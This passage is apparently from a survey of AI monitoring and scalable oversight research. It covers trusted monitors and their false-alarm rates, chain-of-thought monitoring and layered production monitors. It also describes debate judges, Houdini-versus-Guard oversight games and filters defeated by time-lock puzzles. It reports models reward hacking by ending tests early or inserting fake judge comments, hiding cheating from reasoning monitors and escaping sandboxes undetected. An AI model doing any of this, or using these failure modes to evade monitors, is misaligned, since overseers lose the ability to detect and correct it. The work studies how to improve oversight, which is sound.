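Bengio and colleagues tested the plausible set in a game small enough for exact calculation. An agent chose among ten slot machines whose average payoffs depended on ten hidden bits, and the game ended in an explosion if a payoff was too high. A guardrail blocked any choice that was too dangerous under at least one plausible theory. With α near zero, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were common. In between, it did about as well as averaging all the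 theories. The hidden bits have 1,024 possible settings, so a 90% guarantee that the true one stays in the set requires an α below about one in 10,000, which is close to the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

The most obvious way to approximate the imitator with language models is to use a small ensemble of them. Consensus sampling with a single round and only one model assumed safe already applies the pessimistic rule to a fixed list of models, and it abstains where the imitator would ask for help. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between models not designed for this purpose may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. If an ensemble agrees on 95% of the probability at each token, it completes a 200-token answer without asking for help about once in 28,500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues call an ensemble a possible step in the right direction, but are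 reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that its members cover every relevant possibility.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too far from those it has asked about before, instead of weighing candidate models. They prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. The result requires a measure of distance under which what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones. The bound on the average shortfall also shrinks much more slowly when situations have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, ignoring constants, a million steps reduce it by only about half.

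Ebtekar and Cohen use the predictor's uncertainty about unprecedented events as a safeguard. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is very large. After a simple event E that has never happened before, a Solomonoff mixture can't rule out that every later reward will be −L, for the same reason that it can't rule out a sudden change in people's behavior. This lowers the agent's expected reward, and a trusted mentor takes control if it falls below a fixed threshold. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant, the reward-maximizing part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. If K(E) + C is 30 bits, L must be at least about a billion.

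The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one, and the agent needs its help less and less often. But the agent is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and Cohen ran no experiments. The agent also avoids new things whether they are beneficial or harmful, so it can't cause a simple kind of success that its mentors have never achieved. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and the mentor could be unable to stop it.

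## Weaker models as monitors of stronger ones

When the anchor serves as a monitor, the strong model writes freely and the anchor flags outputs that look wrong. Researchers call this *trusted monitoring* when the monitor is too weak to be scheming. The strong model can produce a program that the anchor could never have written, as long as the anchor doesn't flag it. Ratio caps, KL budgets and KL penalties compare the strong model's probabilities with the anchor's, so they hold back useful work that the anchor would rarely produce. Monitoring is therefore attractive when the capability gap is wide, but the protection depends on how many bad outputs the anchor recognizes.

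### From a transcript to an alarm

The monitor's prompt describes the task, explains what counts as misbehavior and includes a record of the strong model's work. The record may be one action, such as a command or a code change, or a whole transcript of actions and their results. It may also include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text the strong model writes before it acts. The monitor replies with a suspicion score, say from 0 to 10, and the system raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

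The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies, and that a detection can trigger automated safeguards or human review. An automated safeguard might hold a command until someone checks it. A review hours later can't undo the action, but it may reveal a pattern and lead the developer to withdraw the model.

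Recall and the false-alarm rate both rise as the threshold falls. A developer can set the false-alarm rate fairly easily because harmless examples are plentiful. If 100 out of 100,000 ordinary actions score above 8, a threshold of 8 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Recall is harder to measure because developers have few real examples of serious misbehavior and must construct most of their test cases. If a monitor catches 80 out of 100 bad cases, sampling error alone means its true recall could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. How the developer constructs the cases can matter even more. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

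### Rare misbehavior and the number of alarms

Suppose a strong model takes a million actions, of which ten are bad, and the monitor has 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags eight of the bad actions and about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all to find the eight bad actions takes 84 hours.

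| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 | 7.4% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | 44% |

Perfect recall would add only two true alarms and raise the share in the second row to 1%. When misbehavior is this rare, the false-alarm rate almost entirely determines whether people can act on the alarms. The base rate matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million actions were bad, the same monitor would raise 8,000 true alarms and about 990 false ones. A developer who tests a monitor on an equal mix of good and bad transcripts will therefore see a much higher share of true alarms than the people who later have to answer them.

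### How a monitor changes the rate of harm

If the strong model attempts something harmful at rate h, and every alarm stops the action in time, then

rate of harm that gets through = (1 − recall) × h.

The anchor's own rate of harm doesn't appear in this formula. A monitor with 80% recall removes four-fifths of the harm the strong model attempts, and the remainder grows in proportion to h. Under a ratio cap, the limit is B times the anchor's rate, regardless of h. The table assumes an anchor that causes the harm once in a million times and a cap of 100.

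| Strong model's rate of attempted harm | Gets through at 80% recall | Gets through at 99% recall | Limit under a ratio cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0002% | 0.00001% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |

If the strong model rarely misbehaves, its rate of harm is already below the cap, so only the monitor reduces it further. If the model always attempts the harm, even a monitor with 99% recall lets through 100 times as much as the cap would.

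The response to an alarm also matters. Suppose the strong model makes ten separate attempts, and the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. If the system only blocks flagged actions, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 89%. If the first alarm shuts the model down, that probability falls to 20%, because an attempt can succeed only if the monitor misses the first one. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, shutting the model down at every alarm would stop it needlessly about once every thousand actions, so someone has to check each alarm first, which takes time.

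It is also optimistic to assume that the monitor's misses are independent. A monitor that misses one kind of back door will probably miss it every time, and a strong model that has found this weakness can keep exploiting it. The formula (1 − recall) × h therefore gives an estimate for cases like those in the test, not an upper limit.

### Setting the threshold by the safe answers it disrupts

Developers often choose a threshold by how much harmless work they are willing to interrupt. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) turns that limit into a guarantee and applies it while the strong model is still writing. A classifier reads the prompt and the answer so far and estimates the *value*, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the strong model continues as usual. At each step, the system removes every candidate token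 that would take the value below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

The result is the distribution closest in KL divergence to the strong model's own among those that assign zero probability to the removed tokens. Unlike in Anchored Decoding, the reference is the model whose safety is in doubt, and the aim is to change its output distribution as little as possible.

The guarantee limits the share of safe answers that the filter disrupts. Suppose a fraction p of the strong model's answers to some prompt are safe. Take all the answers whose value falls below c at some point. When that first happens, the chance that the answer will end up safe is less than c, so this group contains fewer than c/(1 − c) safe answers for every unsafe one. The unsafe ones make up at most 1 − p of all answers. Dividing by the total share of safe answers gives

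share of safe answers disrupted ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

Einbinder and colleagues prove this with the same kind of betting argument that shows the true model stays in a pessimistic imitator's plausible set. They then average over prompts.

| Threshold c | Limit if 99% of answers are safe | Limit if 90% of answers are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 100% |

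The theorem requires the true value, but a developer has only the classifier's estimate. Einbinder and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on a held-out set of the strong model's safe answers, so that the share of safe answers disrupted stays below a level the developer chooses. This works even with a poor classifier, but it controls only false alarms. A classifier that rated every partial answer as certain to be safe would pass the calibration at any threshold and filter out nothing.

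Filtering with the true value also guarantees that every partial answer the filter allows has at least a probability c of ending safely, and that filtering never makes the strong model less safe on average. With an estimated value, the effect on harm depends on the classifier's errors. A hard threshold limits the damage from these errors, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. The more common approach multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ × value), where λ sets the strength of the effect, so every error changes the distribution. With λ = 10 and errors of up to 0.1, as much as 46% of the probability can end up on the wrong tokens.

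### A weaker model reading a stronger one's reasoning

Some misbehavior is hard to recognize from actions alone. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) examines cases where an answer isn't dangerous in itself but the model's reason for giving it may be a concern. It distinguishes questions about what influenced an answer from questions about process, such as which steps the model took or which topics it considered. Most of the evidence for both is in the model's reasoning.

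*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the reasoning helps a monitor. OpenAI was training a reasoning model of the o3-mini generation on programming tasks, rewarding it for code that passed a set of tests. The model found two ways to cheat that worked across the training tasks. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that made the testing software skip them. GPT-4o, a weaker model, served as the monitor.

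When GPT-4o read only the actions and final outputs, its recall was 60%. When it also read the reasoning, its recall rose to 95%. The monitor was no more capable than before, but it missed 5% of cases instead of 40%. Code that stops a program early can have an innocent purpose, but the monitored model often wrote in its reasoning that the purpose was to get around the tests.

This was a favorable case for monitoring because the strong model had no reason to hide its intentions. Baker and colleagues then gave it a reason by including the monitor's verdict in the training reward. After a small amount of this training, the model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but with more training it learned to keep cheating while leaving its intentions out of its reasoning. Training had over-optimized the monitor's score as a proxy reward, much as it over-optimizes a reward model. A developer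 who wants to keep monitoring the model's reasoning therefore has to avoid basing rewards on what that reasoning says.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways readable reasoning might disappear. Developers can accidentally expose the reasoning to the grader. A new architecture might reason in its internal activations instead of in text. Even grading only the final answer can change the reasoning, since the same network produces both.

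### Longer reasoning and more effort

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, built a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's behavior, so it depends on both the monitor and the agent. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of the tests, in which the monitor reads the strong model's reasoning and some context but not its final answer. In one, the strong model gets an exam question and a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the response. In another, the monitor has to identify which theorems the strong model applied to a problem. In a third, the strong model gets a task with information missing, and the monitor predicts whether the strong model will admit this or claim to have finished.

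Guan and colleagues found most frontier models of the time fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't noticeably reduce monitorability.

A weak monitor also did better on a strong model when it had more time to reason before giving its verdict. Being able to read the strong model's reasoning made the monitor more accurate and increased the benefit of extra reasoning time. A developer can therefore make up for part of a monitor's weakness by giving it more computing power. These tests don't establish how the monitor's success varies with the difference in skill between the two models.

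The strong model's size also affects how easy it is to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and Guan and colleagues found the small one easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the small model gets easier oversight but uses more computing power for the same result.

### How much of the evidence a monitor uses

A monitor can also miss evidence that is in plain view. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured how much of the available evidence nine language models used. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. In the test, many customers share a chatbot service. A user asks for a personal detail, the assistant states a value, and the monitor decides whether to release the reply or block it for containing another customer's data. The leaks come from a fault in the service,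 so no model is trying to hide anything.

Xu scored the monitors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that pass. With F as the false-alarm rate,

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × (recall − F).

Recall is the probability of an alarm on leaking replies, and F is the probability of an alarm on clean ones. The difference between them can't exceed the total variation distance, or 1 minus the overlap, so for any monitor that reads one reply at a time,

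balanced accuracy ≤ 1 − ½ × overlap between clean and leaking replies.

If the two kinds of reply overlap by 0.7, no monitor can score above 65%, however capable it is. A monitor reaches this limit by flagging each reply that is more likely to come from a leak than from normal operation.

Xu built test cases with a known overlap, using 40 kinds of personal detail, each with four interchangeable values. In the hardest cases, the user's value and another customer's value were a random pair from the same four, so a leak looked exactly like a clean reply. The overlap was 1, and no monitor could score above 50%. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, as when the assistant gives a delivery address as "O+", a blood type. The overlap was 0, and a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that field scored 100%.

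In the hardest cases, all nine models scored about 50%, which was the best possible score. In the easiest cases, where the best possible score was 100%, they averaged 60.9% and ranged from about 51% to 70%.

The shortfall had no detectable link with capability (rank correlation 0.15), and several of the most capable models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time. On the undecidable cases, Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean replies. Xu acknowledges that nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but weakness clearly wasn't the main problem. Xu added one sentence to the prompt telling the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested both ways, the average in the easiest cases rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. The average in the undecidable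 cases necessarily stayed at about 50%.

### Near-perfect scores with a comparison

To catch a leak that looks like a clean reply, the monitor needs something to compare the reply with. Xu tried two sources, the user's true value from the service's records and a second run of the same request with a different customer's data present. If the answer changes between runs, it depends on data that should not affect it. Half of the tests also included an explicit rule to compare the two values and block the reply if they differed.

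| What the monitor received | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The reply and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The reply and the true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

The last row covers six models. In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run and apply the rule to it. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, mostly because the models repeated the value they had just read. When Xu let them answer that they couldn't verify the reply, they did so in only 12.6% of cases, although that answer was always correct.

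A weak monitor can be close to perfect if the developer supplies both the evidence and a procedure that anticipates where the problem will appear. Xu also tested replies that might leak data in a detail mentioned in passing. A rule that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere. A rule that blocked any difference between the two runs caught 90.4% of leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

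Balanced accuracy makes the other scores look more useful than they are. If a monitor that scores 90% has the same error rate on cases with and without a leak, it raises false alarms on 10% of the cases without one, or 100,000 per million. Repeating the comparison improves the score. With up to eight runs, a monitor that compared only the stated value reached 99.8%, because a leak stays hidden only if every run happens to draw the same value from the other customers.

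The remedy also worked less reliably elsewhere. Xu repeated the test for flattery, in which a model agrees with whatever view the user has expressed. The second run reversed the user's stated view. With the second run and a rule, models averaged 83.9%, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaked data, did no better than chance. In long transcripts, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points, while the others held steady or improved. The main pattern did hold on replies from a real fault in a production server, where the score rose from 51.0% with a single reply to 92.6% with a second run and the rule.

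Xu's first version of the test had a flaw that two frontier models missed. The models reviewed all 40 kinds of detail and approved them as impossible to judge from one reply. A simple count then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by treating large values as suspect. Three of the original findings disappeared after Xu fixed this.

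### Reasoning that no longer reaches the page

Baker and colleagues' 95% result depended on a strong model that wrote down its plans. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a chain of five conditions and advises developers to look for the earliest one that fails. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which a weak monitor can fail to do. But if the strong model never wrote down the relevant reasoning, an earlier condition has failed, and a better monitor won't fix that.

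AISI's tests suggest that this is becoming more common. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study for OpenAI linked this ability to better text prediction in base models, which suggests that it will keep growing as pretraining improves.

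Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they could not easily keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they leave subjects out without being told. This ability does not necessarily make the models harder to monitor in ordinary use. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control over reasoning and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test.

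If the reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor has to rely more on actions. AISI told models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so it may work better when a harmful plan takes many visible steps.

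### Monitoring in production

Developers now routinely monitor their own agents. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, call monitoring the main form of oversight for agents that AI companies use internally, and note that the monitors are often the developers' own internal models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal use as one of three ways to measure alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

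OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out its internal system in layers:

- **Layer 0** uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text.
- **Layer 1** is a model that reviews the agent's work.
- **Layer 2** is an agent that investigates.
- **Layer 3** is a further automated investigation, after which people respond.

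Layering monitors is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem if checks that need little compute cover every action and more intensive ones cover only what looks suspicious. In the example with a million actions, a second reviewer that kept 90% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones would leave about seven true alarms and ten false ones. People could check those in an hour and a half instead of 84 hours. Overall recall would fall from 80% to 72%, because each layer can discard real cases and can't recover those an earlier layer missed. The second reviewer would also have a harder job than its record on ordinary traffic suggests, because every harmless action it reviews has already set off a false alarm.

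OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to get past the monitors. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Audits are good at finding common problems that the monitors miss, but they reveal little about rare ones. In the same example, two bad actions remain among about 999,000 that raised no alarm. An auditor who read 10,000 of those at random would have only about a 2% chance of finding either.

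monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies to test specific claims about monitoring. The claims include that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted, which a developer can't argue from weakness when the monitor is one of its latest models.

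## Oversight measured against the size of the capability gap

A developer who picks a monitor because it is too weak to scheme needs to know how much weaker than the strong model it can be and still be useful. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games between language models of different strengths. In each game, a player called Houdini tries to subvert oversight, and a player called the Guard tries to stop it.

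### From a rating gap to a success rate

Engels and colleagues expressed ability in Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If Houdini's rating is D points above the Guard's, then

Guard's expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time with a deficit of 200 points, 1/(1 + 10) or about 9% with a deficit of 400, and 1% with a deficit of 800.

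Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They gave every model two more ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, based on its results against all the others. Plotting these against the general ratings shows how much general ability helps in each role. They expected a flat line for models too weak to play, then a steady rise, then another flat line once players can't improve further. Results from a simple counting game with a known best strategy roughly followed this pattern.

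The slope of the rising part strongly affects the Guard's chance of winning. If 100 points of general ability add only 50 points of skill in both roles, a general gap of 400 points becomes a gap of 200 in the game, and the Guard's chance rises from 9% to 24%.

| Game | What Houdini tries to do | Effect of general ability | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate villagers without being voted out | Helps both, Guards more | 13.5% |
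| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Helps judges, not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a working program | Helps both, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Helps Guards, barely helps Houdinis | 9.4% |

The success rates assume that the developer uses a chain of overseers of the best possible length. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so its 51.7% success rate represents almost no oversight, even though it is much higher than the rates for the other games. The estimates for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, because the general ratings in the study ranged only from 1,103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1,377 for GPT-4o.

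### How the rules can help the weaker side

Two players with the same general ability may have unequal chances of winning, because the rules can make one role harder. In Backdoor Code, Houdini has to alter a program so that it still passes its hidden tests, supply an input that makes it fail, and avoid the Guard's suspicion. The Guard only has to say whether the program contains a back door. Even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

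Requiring an attacker to succeed several times can also help the Guard. Suppose the Guard has a 9% chance of catching each attempt, as in an otherwise even contest with a 400-point deficit, and Houdini has to get past ten independent checks. The chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (10/11)¹⁰, or 61%. Raising the Guard's chance that much on a single check would take about 480 more rating points. The extra checks don't help if the Guard has the same blind spot at every one.

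Some of the Guards' advantage in Backdoor Code may be temporary. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they more often produced a back door that worked. Their working back doors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those from weaker models. The Guards would therefore lose some of their protection against a model that can write a working back door every time. The scoring also favors the Guards because it counts only whether they flag programs that have a back door, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose, even though it would be useless in practice.

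### Chains of overseers

A trusted model that can't oversee a much stronger one might still oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. They assume that every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the success rates at each step.

Suppose general ability helps both roles equally, point for point, and the rules give the Guard a head start of h rating points. With n equal steps across a total gap of g points, the Guard's deficit at each step is g/n − h, and

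chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − h)/400))]ⁿ.

| Total gap | Guard's head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% | 44% |
| 1,200 | 400 | 1% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| 1,200 | 800 | 9% | 58% | 80% | 83% |

A chain of oversight steps can help a lot when the rules favor the Guard, especially if the capability gap is wide. If the rules give the Guard no advantage, a single step is best because each extra step only adds another chance to fail. When the rules strongly favor the Guard, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points of the gap. But even if a chain raises the success rate from 1% with a single step to 19%, that is still a poor basis for trusting a model.

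In the four games, the estimated success rate generally fell as the gap grew, even with the best chain. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best only for a middle range of gaps. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the results for longer chains. They assumed that a model that passes its step is fully trustworthy and that the steps are independent. In a real chain, an overseer that kept a hidden flaw might pass it on to every later model.

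### Gaps in information and gaps in reasoning

A judge can be at a disadvantage because it lacks a fact or because it can't follow an argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of gap. In *debate*, two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers and a judge chose between them. In *consultancy*, one strong model argued for a single answer while the judge asked it questions. The paper compared both methods with a judge answering alone.

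The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. All are old models now. There were nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program checked that their quotations were genuine. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

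| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden from judge | Debate against answering alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate mainly helped when the judge was missing information. Even then, every judge did better when given the article than when given a debate.

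The judges' mistakes show why a reasoning gap is harder to close. The researchers read 12 debates on logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that information.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When consultants chose their own answers, judges believed them about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Judges in debates were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though somewhat worse at accepting a right one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result.

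### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models and hid nothing from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with one that had no critic, scoring verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

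In the table, the solving gap is the difference between the strong model's and the judge's success rates when each works alone. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in debates where the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solving gap, in points | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 8.5 | 14.0 | 98% |
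| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 8.7 | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.2 | −0.2 | 53% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 31.7 | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 50.0 | 14.0 | 91% |

The first two pairs had almost the same solving gap, but only the first clearly benefited. A simpler prompt reduced its gain to 7.3 points, still a clear improvement. The first pair differed from the other two in the gap between the critic's accuracy at recognizing correct solutions and the judge's accuracy without a critic. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no more accurate than the judge, so it had nothing useful to add. Those judges also tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

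Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The critic's opening message provided nearly all the benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, as in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

### People and weak models as judges

People have benefited from debate more consistently than weak models have. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the accuracy of people judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell slightly to 60.0% after consultancy.

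Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared both kinds of judge. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no source text hidden from the judges. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and didn't improve after consultancy. For model judges with no beliefs planted in advance, the results varied:

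| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The researchers estimated that the gap between debater and judge was widest for people and for small open models such as Gemma. People improved and Gemma got much worse, so the width of the gap can't explain both results. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people who started with a false belief, which left those people more room to improve.

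Increasing panels of weak judges from three models to seven had no significant effect on final accuracy. Discussion among seven varied judges raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while discussion among seven copies of one model slightly lowered it. The copies probably share most of their mistakes.

### Training against a weak judge

All these experiments used a judge only to assess finished work. If the judge's verdict is also the training reward, the strong model can over-optimize it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model's success rate started slightly below the judge's, which was about two-thirds, and soon overtook it.

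Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. When the model was also trained to critique its own solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for training with an answer key.

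The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Training now reduced the judge's accuracy faster, but letting the model rebut the critic nearly restored the final result. Rebuttals had made no difference with the stronger judge, so whether they help may depend on how much the judge can work out alone.

The method needed careful balancing, because in early trials without a word limit the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues expect models trained on debate to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts the players. They also warn that their judge and strong model had similar designs and training data, so a much weaker trusted model might fail in different ways.

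### What a filter with less computing power cannot do

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are some models whose harmful prompts cannot be separated from harmless ones by any filter much faster than the model itself. Better prompts or a good critic might improve a weak judge, but they would not remove this limit.

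The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These let someone quickly lock a message that takes a fixed amount of computing time to open, even with many processors working in parallel. The proof also assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Neither assumption has been proved, but cryptographers consider both plausible.

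The argument works as follows:

1. A harmful request is locked so that opening it takes more computing time than the filter has, but less than the model has.
2. To anything without enough time to open it, the locked request looks like random noise.
3. Harmless prompts also vary in ways that look random, because people can word a request in many ways. A prompt that contains the locked request can therefore look like an ordinary one.
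4. A filter that could tell the two apart would have broken the puzzle faster than the assumption allows.

The model has time to open the request and act on it. The filter blocks both kinds of prompt at nearly the same rate, so its recall is about equal to its false-alarm rate. Training the filter on more examples wouldn't help, because the proof covers every filter that runs fast enough.

Under a second theorem, a filter that reads the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing time than the model, but only for harms that take still more computation to recognize. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognize from the answer.

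The theorem on prompts is about the worst case. For the proof, Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for locked requests and obeys them. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way, or that a small filter will miss most real attacks. It also covers only filters without access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety has to match or exceed spending on capability, which goes further than the theorem. The theorem rules out a small filter that works for every possible model, but one may still work well for a particular model.

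The theorem doesn't affect ratio caps either, because they don't depend on recognizing harm.

Filters also fail for simpler reasons. In experiments by Ball and colleagues, Llama Guard 2, a filter with eight billion parameters, let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. One of the models it protected had only three billion parameters, so a disadvantage in computing power can't explain those misses.

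### Whether general scores predict failure

In most of the games Engels and colleagues studied, models with higher general ratings made better Guards. Gemma 7B was apparently too weak to learn anything from a debate. But the same 400-point gap gave very different estimates in different games, and pairs with nearly equal solving gaps got very different results from a critic. A difference in benchmark scores is therefore a poor way to decide whether a particular monitor is good enough.

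The information a checker receives can matter as much as which model does the checking. Every judge did better when it could read the article, just as Xu's monitors did better when told what to check. The weakened judge in the training experiment was the same model as the standard judge but was allowed less reasoning.

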